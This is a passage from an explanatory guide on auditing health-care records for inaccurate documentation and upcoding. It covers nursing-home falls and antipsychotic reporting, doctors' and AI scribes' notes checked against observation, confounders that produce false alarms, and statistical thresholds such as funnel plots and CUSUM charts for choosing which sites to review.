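The old antipsychotic measure counted drugs that staff reported giving in the past seven days, while the pharmacy claims showed drugs dispensed over a quarter, so the two would disagree even if both records were perfect. A doctor may also prescribe a drug for use only when needed, so a resident may go weeks without taking a drug that the pharmacy has supplied.

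Doctors' orders can also show better care than residents received. HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes’ Inappropriate Use of Antipsychotic Drugs Poses a Risk to Residents* (2026) describes a home in Utah where staff gave a resident an antipsychotic several times a day for weeks after the medical director had ordered them to stop. At a home in Vermont, staff kept giving a man his old dose for a month after his doctor had halved it. A check of the orders would have shown good care in both homes. Pharmacy claims might have revealed the problem later, once a home needed more tablets than the orders called for.

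Suppose an AI tool prompts doctors to prescribe a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, and the clinic's prescribing rate rises from 60% to 75% of eligible patients. If 90% of these prescriptions used to have a matching pharmacy claim and only 76% now do, the share of eligible patients known to have collected the drug has risen only from 54% to 57%, so the prompt seems to have changed the record far more than the treatment. Doctors may have written the extra prescriptions for patients who did not want the drug, or those patients may be paying cash at a pharmacy that files no claim.

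### Serious falls

A serious fall is easier to verify than a drug's use because the resident often ends up in hospital. HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025) searched hospital claims from July 2022 to June 2023 for residents admitted after a fall with a major injury, such as a fracture, a dislocated joint or bleeding around the brain. Nursing homes must complete an assessment that asks about falls whenever a resident leaves for hospital. The researchers linked the claim and the assessment when their dates were no more than a day apart.

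Nursing homes failed to report 18,369 of 42,236 falls, or 43%. Hospital claims are a strong signal because the hospital gains nothing from a nursing home's fall rate and the home cannot edit the hospital's bill. A home could keep a fall out of both records by not sending the resident to hospital, but that is hard to do when the injury is as serious as a broken hip.

The published fall rates were a misleading guide to safety. Homes with the lowest rates, up to 2% of long-stay residents, had failed to report almost two-thirds of the falls in the hospital claims, compared with about one-third for homes with rates of 5% or more. One large New York home with five stars overall had reported three of its 13 falls. Its published rate was 1.3%, compared with a national average of 3.4%.

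Part of this pattern follows from how the researchers grouped the homes. A home that reports fewer of its falls will have a lower published rate, so the low group was bound to contain many poor reporters. The warning to families still holds, because they see only the published rate. But the inspector general's suggestion that low rates reflect unreported falls "rather than an actual low incidence of falls" may go too far. If one home publishes a rate of 1.5% and reports one fall in three, and another publishes 6% and reports two in three, their true rates are about 4.5% and 9%. The first home still has the lower rate, though the gap is twofold rather than fourfold. This calculation is rough because the published rate covers only long-stay residents and includes serious falls that did not lead to a hospital stay.

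### Why homes missed so many falls

The researchers did not investigate why the falls went unreported, but incentives alone don't explain the pattern. Homes have a reason to hide both falls and antipsychotic use, yet they failed to report only about 5% of antipsychotic users. They also did not report 54% of falls among short-stay residents and 27% among long-stay residents, although only the long-stay fall rate affects their star rating.

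Timing probably explains some of it. A nurse may send a resident to hospital with a sore hip and learn only later, if at all, that it was broken. Medicare expects the home to correct the assessment, but staff may be less likely to hear from the hospital about a resident who stayed two weeks and never returned.

The matching rule could also have created some false mismatches. If a short-stay resident went home on Monday, fell there on Tuesday and went to hospital the same day, the dates would match, and the study could count her fall as one the nursing home had missed. The published method does not describe a step to remove such cases. They would mostly involve short-stay residents, so the 27% figure for long-stay residents is probably more reliable. Some real falls could also be missing from the hospital claims, because hospitals don't always code how an injury happened.

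Differences between states suggest that training and supervision also affect reporting. Homes in South Dakota failed to report 21% of falls, and those in California 61%. Ownership mattered less, with for-profit homes failing to report 45% and non-profit homes 39%. An earlier study, HHS OIG's *Home Health Agencies Failed To Report Over Half of Falls* (2023), found that agencies caring for people in their own homes had failed to report 55% of serious falls.

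Medicare is preparing a fall measure that combines claims with nursing homes' assessments. Its expert panel split evenly between two designs. One would use claims only to correct the severity of falls that homes had already reported as minor or harmless. The other would also add falls that appear only in claims. The first design would correct a report from a nurse who didn't know the resident's hip was broken, but it would miss any fall that the home left out. CMS's *Quality Measures* says the agency released technical specifications in November 2025 and would announce the date of public reporting later.

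### Doctors' notes against observation

Checking whether a doctor listened to a patient's lungs requires an observer in the room, because pharmacy and hospital bills can't show it. For *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior*, Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019) sent trained observers to follow nine emergency doctors through 180 patient visits at two American teaching hospitals between 2016 and 2018. The doctors, who were licensed but still in specialist training, knew that observers were watching and recording but thought the study was about how they used their time.

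The researchers checked two parts of each note. The first was the review of systems, in which the doctor asks about symptoms in different parts of the body, such as the heart or the skin. The typical note listed 14 body systems, but the typical recording contained questions or remarks about five. Overall, the recordings confirmed 38.5% of the systems listed. Many doctors used a stock phrase to record all other systems as normal. When the researchers ignored that phrase, the confirmed share rose to 54.2%.

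In the second part, the physical examination, observers confirmed 53.2% of the 1,429 body systems for which the note described something they could have seen. The researchers excluded another 272 systems whose entries an observer could not check, such as a note that the patient was breathing easily, which a doctor can tell at a glance.

The doctors mostly did the examinations relevant to the patient's complaint. Among patients with abdominal, urinary or genital complaints, observers failed to confirm 3 of 55 recorded examinations of that region, compared with 27 of 33 recorded examinations of the ears, nose and throat. Ready-made text for a normal examination is a likely cause of the unconfirmed entries. Medicare had tied payment to the content of notes since the 1990s, which gave hospitals a reason to include such text, but Berdahl and colleagues did not collect billing data.

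The researchers' method favoured the doctors. When a symptom could belong to several body systems, they counted it in the way that maximised what the doctor had done and minimised what the note claimed. Pairs of observers also agreed on about 97% of what they saw. However, a senior doctor also signed each note and may have examined some patients while the observer was elsewhere. Three of the original 12 doctors withdrew, citing privacy, after learning the study's true purpose. The remaining nine were all trainees from one programme and cannot represent doctors in general.

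### AI notes against recordings

Human scribes made little difference in the emergency study. Nearly all visits at one hospital had a scribe and none at the other did, yet observers confirmed 53.6% of examination entries with scribes and 52.8% without. An AI scribe might do better on the review of systems. If it drafts only from the conversation, and the doctor asks about five body systems, the note should list five. But if it starts from a template of normal findings, it can still list systems the doctor never asked about.

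An auditor who has the recording can check such a note for both unsupported statements and omissions. Suppose the recording supports 27 of a note's 30 factual statements, and the conversation contained 36 facts that a doctor would consider relevant, including those 27. The note then has an unsupported share of 10% (3 of 30) and an omission rate of 25% (9 of 36). Reporting only the unsupported share would reward a scribe that wrote very little. Reviewers should list the relevant facts before they read the note.

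An audio recording does not capture a doctor pressing on an abdomen, so an examination finding that the recording doesn't support may still be true. Berdahl and colleagues needed people in the room for this reason. Video would help, though many patients would object to a camera during an examination. Some AI tools may not keep a recording at all.

### Monitors, soap dispensers and payrolls

Devices can check some routine care more cheaply than observers can. Breathing rate is a good candidate because nurses usually count it by eye, and busy ones may estimate. A lack of odd numbers in the charts doesn't suggest estimating, because a nurse who counts for 30 seconds and doubles the result can record only even numbers. It is more suspicious when almost every patient on a ward is recorded as breathing 16 or 18 times a minute. Inaccurate records can affect care because the qSOFA score used in some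 sepsis alerts gives a point for 22 breaths a minute or more. A patient who breathes 26 times a minute but has 18 in the chart may not trigger an alert.

Bedside monitors also make errors. Many sense chest movement through electrodes on the skin, so coughing or turning over can register as extra breaths, and a patient with a blocked airway may move her chest without taking in air. An auditor should therefore compare the charted breathing rate with the median of several minutes of monitor readings from around the same time, rather than with a single reading. The comparison is useless if the charted rate was imported from the monitor.

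Hospitals often measure hand hygiene by having staff watch colleagues and record whether they clean their hands when they should, but people tend to behave better when they know someone is watching. Suppose observers on a ward see 190 of 200 required cleanings, or 95%. Counters in the ward's dispensers record 6,000 uses in a week when staff should have cleaned their hands about 15,000 times, which suggests a rate of 40%. The true rate could be higher, because the counters miss pocket bottles of gel and the estimate of 15,000 may be too high. It could also be lower, because visitors use the dispensers and some people press twice. The counters also don't show whether a nurse cleaned her hands before or after touching the patient. Their readings are more useful for spotting changes on one ward than for judging whether staff met a standard.

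Auditors can use payroll records to check a nursing home's reported staffing. Medicare used to rely on a form that homes filled in around the time of their yearly inspection, when a home might bring in extra staff. Since 2018, Medicare has based staffing ratings on daily hours from payroll and similar records. If a home with 100 residents claims 3.6 hours of nursing per resident per day, it should be able to show 360 paid hours a day. If it can show only 310, the true figure may be 3.1, or the auditor may have missed agency nurses whom the home pays by invoice.

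Daily records also show variation between days that an average hides. A home that provides 4.0 hours on weekdays and 2.6 at weekends averages 3.6 over the week. But payroll shows only the hours an employer paid for. If a salaried manager works late, the extra hours aren't recorded, and a nurse who spends half her shift completing assessments counts the same as one who spends all of it with residents.

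## Confounders that produce false alarms

A salaried manager who works late makes a nursing home's payroll disagree with its staffing report, though both records are honest. An innocent cause of discordance like this is a *confounder*. Most confounders in health data belong to one of six groups:

| Cause | How it creates a gap | Usual direction | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patients changed | New patients arrive with diagnoses but without their old results | More code-only patients | Follow diagnoses the tool has no reason to raise |
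| Coding rules or disease definitions changed | Coders must record a disease more often or less often | A looser rule raises the coded count and a stricter one lowers it | Rerun the count with other definitions |
| The signal is incomplete | The auditor cannot see a result or prescription, or nobody ordered the test | More code-only patients, while untested disease looks like health | Restrict to patients with complete data |
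| Time windows do not match | One source covers a longer period than the other | A short signal window adds code-only patients, and a short code window adds signal-only patients | Rerun with longer windows for both |
| Treatment practice changed | Doctors treat the same disease less, or use a drug for something new | Less treatment makes codes look inflated, and new uses make them look supported | Compare sites by rollout date |
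| The AI tool repaired earlier undercoding | The tool finds true cases that coders used to miss | The coded count rises while the signal stays flat | Have charts reviewed without knowledge of the site |

### Different patients

If more people fall ill, diagnosis codes and the independent signal should rise together, so the comparison allows for a real increase in disease. A false alarm can occur when a change in the patient population affects one source more than the other. Suppose a nearby practice closes and 1,000 of its patients join a clinic. A hundred of them have well-controlled diabetes, but their old laboratory results are not transferred. Their new doctors correctly record the disease, so the clinic gains 100 patients with a diabetes code but no supporting laboratory result.

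Patients seen with an AI tool can also differ from those seen without it in the same department. In *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, a Stanford study of 10,344 emergency visits, doctors used a scribe in 18% of visits. The median age was 38 in those visits and 41 in the others. Younger patients have fewer long-standing diseases, so a simple comparison of diagnosis codes per visit would understate how many codes the scribe adds.

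Hospitals often say that their patients have become sicker. The American Hospital Association attributes 19% of the growth in hospital expenses between 2019 and 2024 to sicker and more complex patients. An auditor can test this explanation with diagnoses that the tool should not raise, such as hip fractures and cataracts that need surgery. Hospitals rarely overlook these, because they bill for the operation. In the hypothetical network of 50,000 adults, coded prevalence rose by 22% in a year. If ageing were the reason, hip fractures and cataract operations should have risen noticeably too. But these diagnoses would not reveal an influx of overweight patients in their forties, so the auditor has to choose diagnoses that match the proposed explanation.

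### A coding rule that removed diabetes from the records

Australia changed its rules for coding diabetes three times between 2008 and 2012. From July 2008, coders could list a condition as an additional diagnosis only if it had affected treatment, investigations or resources during the patient's hospital stay. A second change in July 2010 narrowed the rule for diabetes further. In July 2012, the authorities instead told coders to record diabetes whenever the notes mentioned it.

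AIHW's *Classifications*, from Australia's health statistics agency, reports that hospital stays with a diabetes code fell by 41% in one year, from about 442,000 in 2009–10 to 263,000 in 2010–11. After the reversal, stays with diabetes as an additional diagnosis rose by 250% in a year, while those with it as the principal diagnosis rose by only 8%. The disease itself had not disappeared in between. *Hospital Morbidity Coding* (Davis, 2014) notes that clinical audits in Australia and elsewhere found diabetes in 11% to 25% of hospital patients. The coded rate was 8% in 2004–05 and 2.5% in 2010–11.

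Assareh, Achat and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of change in coding rules on recording diabetes*, studied admissions of patients with diabetes to public hospitals in New South Wales. Hospitals failed to record the disease in 8.4% of admissions before strict coding rules were introduced, 32.5% while they applied and 6.9% afterwards. A hospital that switched on a coding tool in July 2012 would therefore have seen a large increase in diabetes codes, mostly because the strict rules had ended. Comparing it with other hospitals would have removed only part of this error, because hospitals responded to the rules differently. The gap between the hospitals with the highest and lowest rates was 50% under the strict rules, about twice as wide as before or after. An auditor therefore needs several comparison hospitals, since any single one may have responded to a rule change unusually strongly or hardly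 at all.

A change in American diagnosis codes shows why an auditor should rerun the count with another definition. In October 2015, American hospitals and doctors switched to ICD-10-CM, which has almost five times as many codes as the previous set. Insurers and researchers group these codes into broader categories. Ellis, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *Diagnostic Category Prevalence in 3 Classification Systems*, followed more than 18 million privately insured people across the change using three grouping systems. In the system the government uses to adjust payments to insurers, recorded diabetes with chronic complications rose by 92.4% at once. A second system, designed for general research and quality measurement, showed no large change in diabetes with complications.

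Most of the jump was relabelling. The new code set has single codes that link diabetes to another condition, and the payment system counts many of them as complications. Before the change, about 28 people per 10,000 had a code for diabetes with chronic complications in a given month, and 117 had one for diabetes without complications. After the change, the rate with complications rose by about 25 and the rate without them fell by about 22. Recorded heart attacks more than doubled in the same payment system, because it had begun to include a common type that the research system already counted.

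A year later, another rule changed how severe diabetes appeared in coded records. The American Academy of Family Physicians told its members that coders should now assume a link between diabetes and certain other conditions. For example, they should record kidney disease in a patient with type 2 diabetes as a complication of the diabetes unless the notes indicate otherwise. An auditor can avoid both false alarms by counting everyone with any diabetes code, regardless of complications.

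### Missing results

A laboratory signal can be missing because the auditor has no access to it or because nobody did the test. *Missing laboratory results data in electronic health databases* (2016) shows why the difference matters. The study used Mini-Sentinel, a drug-safety database that the FDA developed from the records of insurers and health systems. It followed 81,785 adults with no signs of diabetes for up to a year after they started an antipsychotic drug. The researchers counted new diabetes cases from diagnosis codes and diabetes drugs. Adding anyone with a glucose or HbA1c result in the diabetic range identified 21% more cases.

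The 21% is an average across three very different sites. Laboratory data raised the diabetes rate by 58% and 117% at two health systems that had outpatient results for at least 90% of their members. It raised the rate by 5% at the third site, a national insurer that typically received results for only 15% to 30% of patients. The insurer's increase was smaller because it had fewer results to compare with the codes, but an auditor could easily conclude that doctors at its clinics coded diabetes more completely. Some of the added cases were probably false, because a single raised result was enough to count a patient as having diabetes.

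Patients with no test results on file had implausibly low rates of diabetes, even when it was identified only from diagnosis codes and drugs. At the larger health system, the rate was 2.5 new cases per 100 patients a year among those with a result and 0.3 among those without. Diabetes often has no symptoms, so a doctor who doesn't test for it will rarely diagnose it. Some of the untested patients presumably had the disease, but they would have neither the code nor the signal, so an auditor using a two-by-two table would count them as agreement.

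When the insurer had no laboratory result for a patient, often the patient had been tested but the laboratory had not sent the result. Patients without a result still developed diabetes at a rate of 6.0 per 100 a year, compared with 11.9 among those with one. If the two groups were followed for similar lengths of time, roughly half of the insurer's coded or treated cases had no laboratory result. An auditor who took a missing result as evidence against a diagnosis would have treated many correct diagnoses as unsupported.

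Gaps in pharmacy data and other health records also produce code-only patients. A patient who pays cash for a cheap drug leaves no insurance claim, and when a patient changes insurer in October, the new insurer can't see the previous nine months of prescriptions. *Characterizing and Managing Missing Structured Data in Electronic Health Records* reports that patients who use several health systems leave gaps in the records of each.

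An auditor can test whether missing data caused the gap by repeating the comparison using only patients with complete data, meaning continuous insurance, at least one laboratory result in each period and, if the signal is a drug, claims for other medicines. If so, the gap should nearly close. The auditor should not use this group to estimate how common the disease is, because patients with laboratory results are more likely to be ill, as the Mini-Sentinel figures show.

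### Time windows and treatment habits

A shorter time window can miss test results. In one group of patients in the Japanese study *Characteristics of hospital differences in missing of clinical laboratory test results*, 43.9% had no HbA1c result in the 90 days before a prescription, and 37.8% had none in the 180 days before. An auditor who shortened the window from 180 days to 90 would lose the signal for about 6% of the group.

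Mismatches can also arise at the end of a reporting year. If the codes run to December but the laboratory data stop in September, everyone diagnosed in the autumn may appear as code-only. The opposite happens when a patient with stable diabetes sees her doctor in December and not again for 13 months. The calendar year in between has no code, but her earlier results still count as a signal. Rerunning the check with longer windows for both sources should shrink a gap caused by timing, while false codes will remain unsupported.

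Changes in treatment are harder to spot because doctors may have good reasons for them. If hospitals become more reluctant to transfuse, accurate anaemia codes will look inflated. If doctors start treating diabetes earlier, more patients will keep their HbA1c below the diagnostic threshold, and accurate diabetes codes will look inflated too.

Rollout dates can help separate these changes from the effect of a tool. For example, ten clinics might get the tool in January and ten more in July, with a new treatment guideline appearing in April. If the code-only share rises at all 20 clinics in April, the guideline is the likely cause. The tool is the likely cause if the share instead rises in each group when that group gets the tool. Holmgren and colleagues made a similar comparison at the University of California, San Francisco, which offered scribes to 2,018 doctors, beginning in August 2023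 and more widely from March 2024. They compared each adopter's visits before and after that doctor's start date. Randomly assigned start dates would make such comparisons more reliable.

Without such a comparison, an auditor may blame the tool for a trend that started before it, such as the national rise in billed visit levels. Trilliant Health's *Changes in Coding Intensity Suggest How Upcoding Is Happening Across Outpatient Settings* (2025) found that the share of emergency visits billed at level four rose from 32.5% to 39.6% between 2018 and 2023.

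### Chance and regression to the mean

Auditors tend to look first at the sites where a metric has grown most, and some of that growth will be luck. Suppose 200 clinics each have 100 coded patients, and the long-run share of unsupported codes is 10% and isn't changing. In the 20 clinics with the largest increase, the measured share will rise on average from about 6% to 14%. The following year it will be back near 10%, so a warning letter sent to those clinics would appear to have worked. With 2,500 coded patients per clinic, the apparent increase would be only about 1.5 percentage points.

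This return towards the average is called regression to the mean, and it has misled people about Medicare's readmission penalties. Readmissions fell at the hospitals Medicare penalised first. Joshi, Nuckols and colleagues examined 3,258 hospitals in *Regression to the Mean in the Medicare Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*. Among those with too many heart failure readmissions, the ratio of actual to expected readmissions fell from 1.086 to 1.038 over the next three years. When the researchers selected hospitals the same way from a period before the programme, the ratio fell almost as much, from 1.089 to 1.044. Regression to the mean explained 74% to 87% of the improvement for the three conditions they studied.

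An auditor can avoid the problem by choosing sites using one year's data and measuring the gap using the next year's. If waiting is impractical, the auditor can split each site's patients at random, choose sites using one half and measure the gap in the other. The Blue Cross study of hospital billing also picked out the tenth of hospitals where case complexity grew most. Luck probably explains little of their rise, because complexity climbed steadily over almost three years. Luck in the first and last quarters would have produced only a low start and a high finish.

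### Better recording or false coding

The hardest confounder to rule out is a tool that improves recording. Better recording and false coding both begin when a clinic turns on the tool, and both raise only the diagnoses it proposes, so comparing rollout dates or tracking unrelated diagnoses can't tell them apart. In Healthcare Innovation's *What’s the Link Between Ambient Scribes and Increased Coding Intensity?*, Trilliant's research chief, Allison Oakes, acknowledged that there was no hard evidence to distinguish the two at the six health systems with AI scribes.

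A tool that improves recording eventually runs out of missed cases. The network's signal-only patients fell by 200, from 800 before deployment to 600 a year later, while its coded patients rose by 1,000. If codes kept rising at that rate and the signal-only group barely shrank, better recording would become hard to believe as the explanation. An auditor can also follow newly coded patients over later years. Those who have diabetes will tend to have raised results or need treatment, although good early care will keep some results normal.

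A blinded chart audit, in which reviewers don't know where each chart came from, gives a faster answer. The auditor mixes records from clinics with and without the tool, from before and after deployment, and removes clinic names, dates and proposed codes. Reviewers then apply one written definition to every chart. If they confirm 85% of codes from before the tool and 84% from after it, most of the extra codes are sound, but if the second figure is 65%, many are not. The sample should also include patients without the code, to show whether the tool has reduced missed diagnoses.

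Hiding the clinic's name may not be enough to blind reviewers. Castro and colleagues found that AI scribes' notes tend to be longer, so an experienced reviewer could often guess which notes came from an AI scribe. Reviewers should therefore judge the test results and treatment before they see the visit note.

### The network's extra codes

Of the network's 1,000 extra coded patients, 300 had laboratory support and 700 did not. The 300 supported codes do little to help choose between explanations, because a careful tool and a careless one that reads laboratory results would both find patients with raised results whom coders had missed.

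Missing data can't explain the extra codes by itself. If the laboratory feed had simply lost some results, supported codes would have become unsupported, and the total would have stayed at 4,500. Missing data could only explain why new codes that are correct lack support, for example because the patients had their tests elsewhere. If the code is for diabetes, the 700 might divide as follows under each explanation:

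| Extra code-only patients | Better recording | Correct codes, missing data | False coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| No HbA1c result in the window | 60 | 590 | 70 |
| No raised result in the window, but an older one or long-term insulin | 570 | 60 | 50 |
| Only normal results and no other support | 70 | 50 | 580 |

Restricting the check to patients with results leaves 640 of the 700 if the cause is better recording, 630 if it is false coding and 110 if it is missing data. The auditor can therefore identify missing data this way, but can't tell the other two causes apart. If the auditor then also accepts older results and insulin as support, 70 remain if the cause is better recording and 580 if it is false coding. A blinded chart review can confirm the cause.

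In real networks, a tool will usually improve the recording of some patients and add false diagnoses to others. In the earlier breakdown of this network's diabetes codes, 340 of the extra patients had only normal results and no drugs, and 110 had good evidence of diabetes. The other 250 were unclear because they had no test or took a drug with several uses. If reviewers confirmed diabetes in 40% of the unclear group, all of the 110 and none of the 340, then 210 of the 700 codes would be right and 490 wrong.

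### When a confounder hides gaming

Confounders can also hide false records. Under Australia's strict rules, the share of diabetic patients' admissions in which New South Wales hospitals recorded diabetes fell from about 92% to about 68%. At a hospital with 1,000 such admissions a year, diabetes codes would have fallen from 916 to 675. If the hospital had also put the code on 241 admissions of people without diabetes, the total would have stayed at 916 and looked normal. Only a patient-by-patient comparison would have shown that 26% of the codes were false.

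A change in paperwork can also hide worsening care. Ody, Msall and colleagues (2019) found that the fall in readmissions under Medicare's penalty programme was illusory or overstated, partly because a new claim format let hospitals list more diagnoses. The longer lists raised expected readmissions, just as fuller coding can raise expected deaths from sepsis. A hospital whose readmissions rose by 3% would still appear to improve if the expected number rose by 8%. The auditor should look at the unadjusted count of readmissions alongside the adjusted figure.

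The tests for innocent causes can also hide gaming. Restricting the check to patients with laboratory results excludes untested patients, whose records are least likely to contradict a false code. The network had 90 code-only patients with no HbA1c result and no diabetes drugs. Offering them blood tests would settle many of these cases and would be good care for anyone who did have diabetes. Similarly, counting any diabetes code avoids false alarms when complications move between categories, but it would miss a tool that added complications without evidence.

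Comparison sites can hide false coding if they also code falsely. A difference-in-differences calculation subtracts the change at the sites without the tool, including any unsupported codes that came from older software or staff training. Subtracting the national rise in visit levels has the same drawback, since Trilliant calls that rise upcoding in the title of its analysis. The auditor also has to review a sample of charts from the comparison sites to find out how much false coding the subtraction removes.

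## Thresholds that warrant an audit

Chart reviews are slow and expensive, so an auditor who monitors many sites needs a rule for choosing which ones to review. An *audit threshold* is the size or persistence of discordance at which the auditor starts a chart review. The right threshold depends on the condition and the site. A code-only share of 12% might be ordinary for diabetes at a teaching hospital and alarming for hip fractures. The threshold also depends on how many sites have a real problem, what a review costs, and what happens to a site flagged by mistake.

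### Ranking by percentile

Medicare uses the simplest kind of rule, a percentile cutoff, in PEPPER (the Program for Evaluating Payment Patterns Electronic Report), which shows each hospital how its billing compares with that of others. For each billing pattern that Medicare considers risky, the report gives the share of the hospital's stays that fit the pattern. CMS's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the reports sets the upper limit at the 80th percentile, so a hospital at or above it is a "high outlier". Patterns that concern coding also have a lower limit at the 20th percentile, because a very low rate can mean that a hospital codes too little. Hospitals should look first at their national rank, then at their regional and state ranks.

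These rules are current. CMS paused the PEPPER reports in 2023, and HCC Buddy's *PEPPER relaunch wraps in September* (2026) describes their return to ordinary hospitals in December 2025 and to other types of facility during 2026.

Brundage Group's sample report *Short-term Acute Care Hospital PEPPER* (2026) lists a hospital as a high outlier because 79 of its 317 surgical stays between April and June 2025 (24.9%) lasted one day, above the national 80th percentile of 22.0%. But the 95% score interval for 79 out of 317 runs from 20.5% to 30.0%, so chance alone could have put the hospital above the threshold. The outlier rule doesn't account for this, except by hiding counts below 11.

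The hospital's own history is more informative. Its share of one-day stays jumped from 17.4% to 33.0% in a single quarter of 2024 and stayed above the national limit for the next three quarters, while the limit hardly moved. That jump is too large to be chance, but a change in surgery might explain it, since the most common one-day stays were for heart valve replacements done through a catheter. About half of such patients across the region left within a day, compared with 70% at this hospital.

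An auditor could rank hospitals by code-only share in the same way that PEPPER ranks them, although PEPPER compares claims with other claims and so is not a discordance check. The ranking would share PEPPER's weaknesses. RACmonitor's *Understanding the PEPPER* points out that a hospital with sicker patients should expect to report more complications, and that the data are comparative, "not a measure of whether one is doing things right or wrong". A percentile rule also misses any change that all hospitals share. If they all install the same coding tool and their code-only shares double, the 80th percentile doubles too, and the rule flags the same hospitals as before.

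### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose 50 of 1,000 hospitals inflate their codes. A check flags 80% of those 50 and 5% of the other 950, which gives 40 true alarms and about 48 false ones. Although the check is right about 94% of all hospitals, a flagged hospital is slightly more likely to be honest than not. If π is the share of hospitals that inflate codes, *t* the share of those that the check flags and *f* the share of honest hospitals that it flags, the probability that a flag is right is

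π*t* / (π*t* + (1 − π)*f*),

or 46% here. If only 10 hospitals inflated codes, it would be 14%. If 200 did, it would be 80%.

A top-fifth rule does worse because it flags 200 hospitals regardless of their conduct. At most a quarter of those flags can be correct, because only 50 hospitals inflate codes. If the rule caught 40 of them, only a fifth of its flags would be correct.

Requiring a second flag the following year removes some false alarms, but a hospital with unusual patients this year will probably have them next year too. If half of the 48 false alarms recur, 32 inflating hospitals and 24 honest ones are flagged twice, so 57% of the double flags are right. If the two years' errors were unrelated, only two or three honest hospitals would be flagged twice, and over 90% of the double flags would be right. Adding a second signal with different weaknesses, such as pharmacy claims when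 the first signal was laboratory results, removes more of the false alarms than another year of the same signal.

### Control limits on a funnel plot

A funnel plot puts each site's result on the vertical axis and its number of patients on the horizontal one. The control limits on either side of the average narrow as numbers grow, because chance moves a large site's result less than a small one's. The formula for the limits is

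*p* ± *z*√(φ*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*),

where *p* is the overall average and *n* the number of patients at the site. Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues (2023), in *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance*, describe two customary levels. An "alert" (*z* = 1.96) should occur by chance at 5% of ordinary sites, counting both high and low results, and an "alarm" (*z* = 3.09) at 0.2%. An alert means someone should tell the site that its results may be drifting, while an alarm may start a formal review.

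The factor φ allows for overdispersion, which is variation between sites beyond what chance would produce. Honest hospitals differ in their patients, laboratories and data completeness, so φ is usually above 1. Analysts commonly estimate it by measuring each site's distance from the average in standard errors, squaring the distances and averaging them. When Pavlou and colleagues compared deaths after heart surgery at 41 hospitals in England and Wales, φ was 4.39, which makes the limits about twice as wide. Several hospitals fell outside the uncorrected limits, but after the correction one hospital had an alert for high mortality and none had an alarm.

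Suppose the average code-only share in a discordance check is 7% and a site has 400 coded patients. If φ is 1, the upper alert limit is 9.5% and the upper alarm limit is 10.9%, so a share of 11% triggers an alarm. If φ is 4, the limits rise to 12.0% and 14.9%, and the same share is below both.

The correction can therefore hide the problem the auditor is looking for. If a quarter of the sites inflate their codes, the added spread raises φ, and the limits widen until they include those sites. Pavlou and colleagues suggest, among other remedies, deciding in advance how much variation between sites is tolerable. An auditor of AI tools could base that decision on data from before any site had such a tool.

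Very large and very small sites need separate attention. The limits in the formula above keep narrowing as *n* grows, so a trivial difference at a huge hospital can set off an alert. REF's *Methods for Comparing Clinical Outcomes across Institutions*, which summarises work by the statistician David Spiegelhalter, describes adding a fixed variance between sites instead of multiplying by φ, so that the limits stop narrowing and run almost parallel. For a hospital with 10,000 coded patients, the upper alert limit is 8.0% when φ is 4, but 11.0% when the added variance assumes a standard deviation of two percentage points between honest sites.

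At small sites, the actual false-alarm rate can differ greatly from the nominal one. Seaton and Manktelow (2012), in *The probability of being identified as an outlier*, trace this partly to the fact that deaths come in whole numbers, as code-only patients also do. At an honest clinic with 20 coded patients and a true share of 7%, the formula should produce a high alarm about once in 1,000 trials, but it produces one about once in 90 because five code-only patients are enough to trigger it. Exact binomial limits avoid this error.

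When an auditor compares hundreds of sites, some will cross an alert limit by chance. Among 950 honest hospitals, about 24 would be above the upper limit even if φ were exactly right. Pavlou and colleagues recommend controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are due to chance. If the auditor accepts a rate of 10% among 1,000 sites, a lone outlier needs a *p*-value below 0.0001 to be flagged, but 40 sites can all be flagged if each has a *p*-value below 0.004. This method accounts only for chance, so it can still flag a site with an honest but unusual mix of patients.

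### Slow drift

A single-year funnel plot can miss a small but persistent excess of deaths. Termorshuizen, Brinkman and colleagues (2026), in *Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as ‘in control’*, studied 759,498 admissions to 88 Dutch intensive care units over 11 years. Only 4 of 877 yearly results were above the wide upper limit, but some units were near the top of the funnel year after year without crossing the limit. Even among results inside the narrow limits, the odds of death for similar patients at two randomly chosen units typically differed by 13%. The researchers caution that a high mortality ratio over several years warrants a closer look but doesn't prove poor care.

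A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, is designed to find such small shifts. Each month the auditor calculates *z*, the distance of the site's result from its baseline in standard errors, and updates a running total:

*S*<sub>new</sub> = max(0, *S*<sub>old</sub> + *z* − *k*).

The allowance *k*, often 0.5, lets the total fall back towards zero in ordinary months. The auditor investigates when the total passes a limit *h*, often 4 or 5.

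Suppose a site has 400 newly coded patients a month and its code-only share rises from 7.0% to 8.3%, or one standard error. The CUSUM total then grows by about 0.5 a month and passes 5 after roughly ten months. The upper alarm limit on a monthly funnel plot would take about 55 months on average to catch the same shift. The two rules have similar false alarm rates, once in 930 months for the CUSUM and once in 1,000 for the funnel plot. Across 1,000 sites, however, the CUSUM would still produce about 13 false alarms a year.

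These figures assume that months are independent and that the baseline is right. If the baseline comes from a period when the tool was already adding false codes, those codes will count as normal. A change in coding rules will also trigger the chart, but at every site at once, which makes the cause easy to spot.

### Fixed growth cut-offs

Growth since an earlier period, (after − before) / before, is the easiest measure to explain to a hospital's managers. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's anaemia study used a cut-off of 30%. A growth cut-off catches abrupt changes, including at sites that started well below average and would not yet stand out in a ranking. It does not detect inflation that was present from the start.

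Clinic size also strongly affects how often the rule flags growth that is due to chance. Chance alone produces growth of 30% or more about one time in five at a clinic that expects 20 coded patients in each period, and about one time in 250 at a clinic that expects 200. An auditor can also require the confidence interval for the growth to exclude zero.

An auditor who tracks only growth in the code can miss a serious change in its accuracy. In the hypothetical network of clinics with 50,000 adult patients, the number of coded patients rose by 22%, below a 30% cut-off, while the number of code-only patients more than tripled. The auditor would do better to apply the cut-off to the code-only share.

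### A threshold based on costs

None of these rules includes a reason for setting the threshold at the 80th percentile, 1.96 standard errors or 30%. Pavlou and colleagues note that the choice depends on the consequences of a false flag and the importance of finding true ones. An auditor can make that trade-off explicit.

Let *C* be the cost of a review, *H* the harm that the review would prevent if the problem is real, and *P* the probability that it is real. Reviewing a site costs *C*, and leaving it alone costs *PH* on average. The auditor should therefore review the site when

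*PH* > *C*, or *P* > *C* / *H*.

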